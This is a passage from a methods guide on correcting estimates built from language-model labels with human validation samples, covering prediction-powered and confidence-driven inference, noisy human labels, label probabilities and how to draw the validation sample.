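Suppose g is 0.75 for commits the language model calls fixes, and people label 5% of those commits. An unselected commit keeps the value 0.75. A selected commit gets 0.75 + 0.25/0.05 = 5.75 if the person confirms that it is a fix, and 0.75 − 0.75/0.05 = −14.25 if the person does not. These values make no sense for a single commit, but they average out to the true share because each selected commit represents twenty. Researchers who do not know the selection probability cannot tell how many commits each selected commit represents.

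The method therefore works even if g is a poor prediction, but a better prediction makes the result more precise. Egami and colleagues tested this on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, with labels from GPT-3. Compared with using human labels alone, the correction reduced the typical error by 14% when GPT-3 received no examples and 31% when it received five.

They also estimated how common various categories were in smaller data sets, using 100 human labels and an older open-weight model, Flan-UL2. For misinformation, where the model was 78% accurate, the typical error fell from 5.0 to 4.3 percentage points. For hate speech, where the model was 36% accurate, the error fell only from 3.7 to 3.6 points.

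The corrected values are suitable only for estimating shares and relationships. A researcher who needs a list of bug fixes still has to use the original labels or have people check them.

### Labelling the items where the model is likely to be wrong

A random sample includes many items that the language model labels correctly, and these reveal little about its errors. Gligorić and colleagues therefore propose *confidence-driven inference*. The language model labels every text and is then asked how probable it is that each label is correct. As human labels come in, a small statistical model estimates how often the language model errs at each level of stated confidence. Items with a higher estimated chance of error are then more likely to be sent to human annotators. Ideally, the probability of selecting an item is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error.

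Suppose a model mislabels 40% of its low-confidence commits, which make up a fifth of the data, and 4% of the rest. Under the square-root rule, each low-confidence commit is about three times as likely to be selected as each of the others. With 300 human labels for 10,000 commits, people would label about 132 of the 2,000 low-confidence commits and 168 of the other 8,000. Dividing each correction by the commit's selection probability keeps the estimate unbiased. The rule improves precision about as much as adding a third more human labels would.

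Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on five estimates, using 500 human labels for each. The table shows gains as the percentage of extra human labels needed for the same precision. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Estimate | Gain with confidence-driven sampling | Gain with random sampling and full weight | Intervals from model labels alone that contain the true value |
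|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Affirming words and global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The two corrected methods differ both in how they sample and in how they weight the model's labels. The confidence-driven method tunes the weight, λ, while the other gives the model's labels full weight. Some of the improvement therefore comes from tuning λ, which researchers can also do with an ordinary random sample. The negative gains show that a correction that gives the model's labels full weight can be less precise than leaving the model out.

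*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to studies that decide how many items to label as they go. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable if researchers keep checking the result and stop when it looks precise enough. The new method's intervals remain valid under repeated checking if every item has a minimum chance of being selected. On human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

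### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections treat the human labels as true, so they move the estimate towards any mistake that the annotators share.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second layer of correction. Two people label every item in the validation sample, and an expert then gives a final label to a random part of it. If g is a prediction from the language model's label and μ a prediction that also takes the two people's labels into account, the corrected value is

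Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (μ − g) + (R × V)/(π × ρ) × (A − μ)

R is 1 if the item is in the validation sample, and V is 1 if the expert reviewed it. A is the expert's label, and ρ is the probability that an item in the validation sample goes to the expert. The middle term corrects for the model's errors using the ordinary human labels, and the last term corrects for errors in those human labels using the expert's.

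In many software studies, a third person sees only the items on which two annotators disagree. ρ is therefore zero for the rest, and nobody can detect errors that both annotators made. Chew and Williams's method lets researchers send most disagreements to the expert, as long as items on which people agree also have a known chance of review. In their simulations, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone, provided that the ordinary human labels were informative. The method still assumes that the expert is right.

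### Keeping the model's probabilities

A model may give the label "fix" a probability of 0.99 for one commit and 0.55 for another. Recording only "fix" for both discards information that could make a correction more precise. Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of every category, then compared estimates made with these probabilities to estimates made with only the most likely category. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for estimates of how types of protest event vary by year and region. The first figure in each pair is the error with probabilities, and the second is the error with only the most likely category.

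| Model | No correction | Prediction-powered correction | Design-based supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.80 / 3.98 | 4.40 / 5.21 | 4.12 / 4.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.46 / 3.47 | 4.38 / 5.34 | 4.09 / 4.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.06 / 3.41 | 4.53 / 5.40 | 4.30 / 4.40 |

With 450 human labels and no model, the error was 5.19. Probabilities improved every corrected estimate in all three of the study's data sets. The improvement was 3% to 21% with the prediction-powered correction and 1% to 4% with design-based supervised learning. Without a correction, probabilities helped in only five of nine cases.

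On the protest data, the uncorrected estimates were the most accurate. They vary little because they use thousands of labels, and the models' bias was small on this data. But a researcher with 450 human labels cannot be sure that the bias is small, and the confidence intervals of an uncorrected estimate do not account for it. Corrected estimates have a somewhat larger typical error, but researchers can trust their confidence intervals.

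### When human labels alone do nearly as well

With top labels only, the prediction-powered correction in Wang and Li's protest data was slightly less accurate than the 450 human labels alone. It gave the model's labels full weight. For the share of a single category, κ indicates roughly how much a correction can gain. If a person and a model use the label equally often and the unlabelled data set is very large, 300 human labels are worth this many:

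| κ between model and person | Full weight | Tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 210 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 590 |
| 0.9 | 1,500 | 1,580 |

If a correction gives the model's labels full weight, a model with a κ below 0.5 makes the estimate worse than human labels alone. Tuning the weight prevents this, but at a κ of 0.3 the correction adds only 10% to the value of the human labels. At a κ of about 0.7, which models have reached on maintenance categories, it can nearly double that value.

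Even a corrected estimate may be too imprecise to detect a small difference between groups. Suppose groups A and B have 5,000 commits each, people label 150 in each group, and the model's labelling errors create a false difference between the groups. Without correction, the interval for that difference is 4.5 to 8.0 points. With a tuned correction, the margin of error grows to 6.5 points either way, so the false difference usually disappears, but a real difference of 5 points would usually go undetected too. Human labels alone would have a margin of 9.8 points. A margin of 3 points would take about 830 human labels per group with the correction, or 1,600 using human labels alone.

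Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared 21 ways of using human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without further correction, left the rate of false findings at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to about 5% with 100 human labels, but the correction methods missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than simple replacement did. Using 100 human labels alone gave false findings in about 10% of comparisons. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

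This seems to conflict with the gains that Gligorić and colleagues report. One likely reason is that Baumann and colleagues used at most about 10,000 texts per task, and the human labels could cover up to 70% of them, which leaves less information for model labels to add. Many of their comparisons also concern one category out of dozens, and a sample of a few hundred texts contains few examples of each. Corrections are more useful for studying a common category in 100,000 commits than a rare one in 2,000.

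### Drawing the validation sample

Researchers who plan to correct their results, not just report κ, need to select validation items at random from the data they will analyse and record each item's chance of selection. A sample of only the commits on which several models disagree is unsuitable because it leaves out the errors the models share. A sample from which annotators have dropped the ambiguous commits is also unsuitable, unless the researchers exclude such commits from the analysis too.

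The sample also has to cover every group in the comparison. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends dividing the sample by the subgroups that researchers plan to analyse, such as time periods or data sources. If agents wrote 5% of the commits, a simple random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of theirs, too few to estimate the model's errors on them. Researchers can instead select 150 commits from agents and 150 from people, and weight each group by its actual number of commits when they estimate overall shares.

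Fang and colleagues also advise keeping the validation items out of the prompt and any training data. Researchers should use different items to choose the prompt, because a prompt that happens to suit the validation sample makes the correction too small. If they change the prompt or model version, they can still use people's labels, but they have to run the new version on the validation sample and recalculate the correction.

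The sample size should depend on the smallest difference that would matter to the study. Researchers can estimate the model's error rates from a pilot of perhaps 100 items, then calculate how many human labels each group needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package for this calculation. If the team can't collect that many labels, it can merge categories, compare fewer groups or report the shares without testing for a difference.
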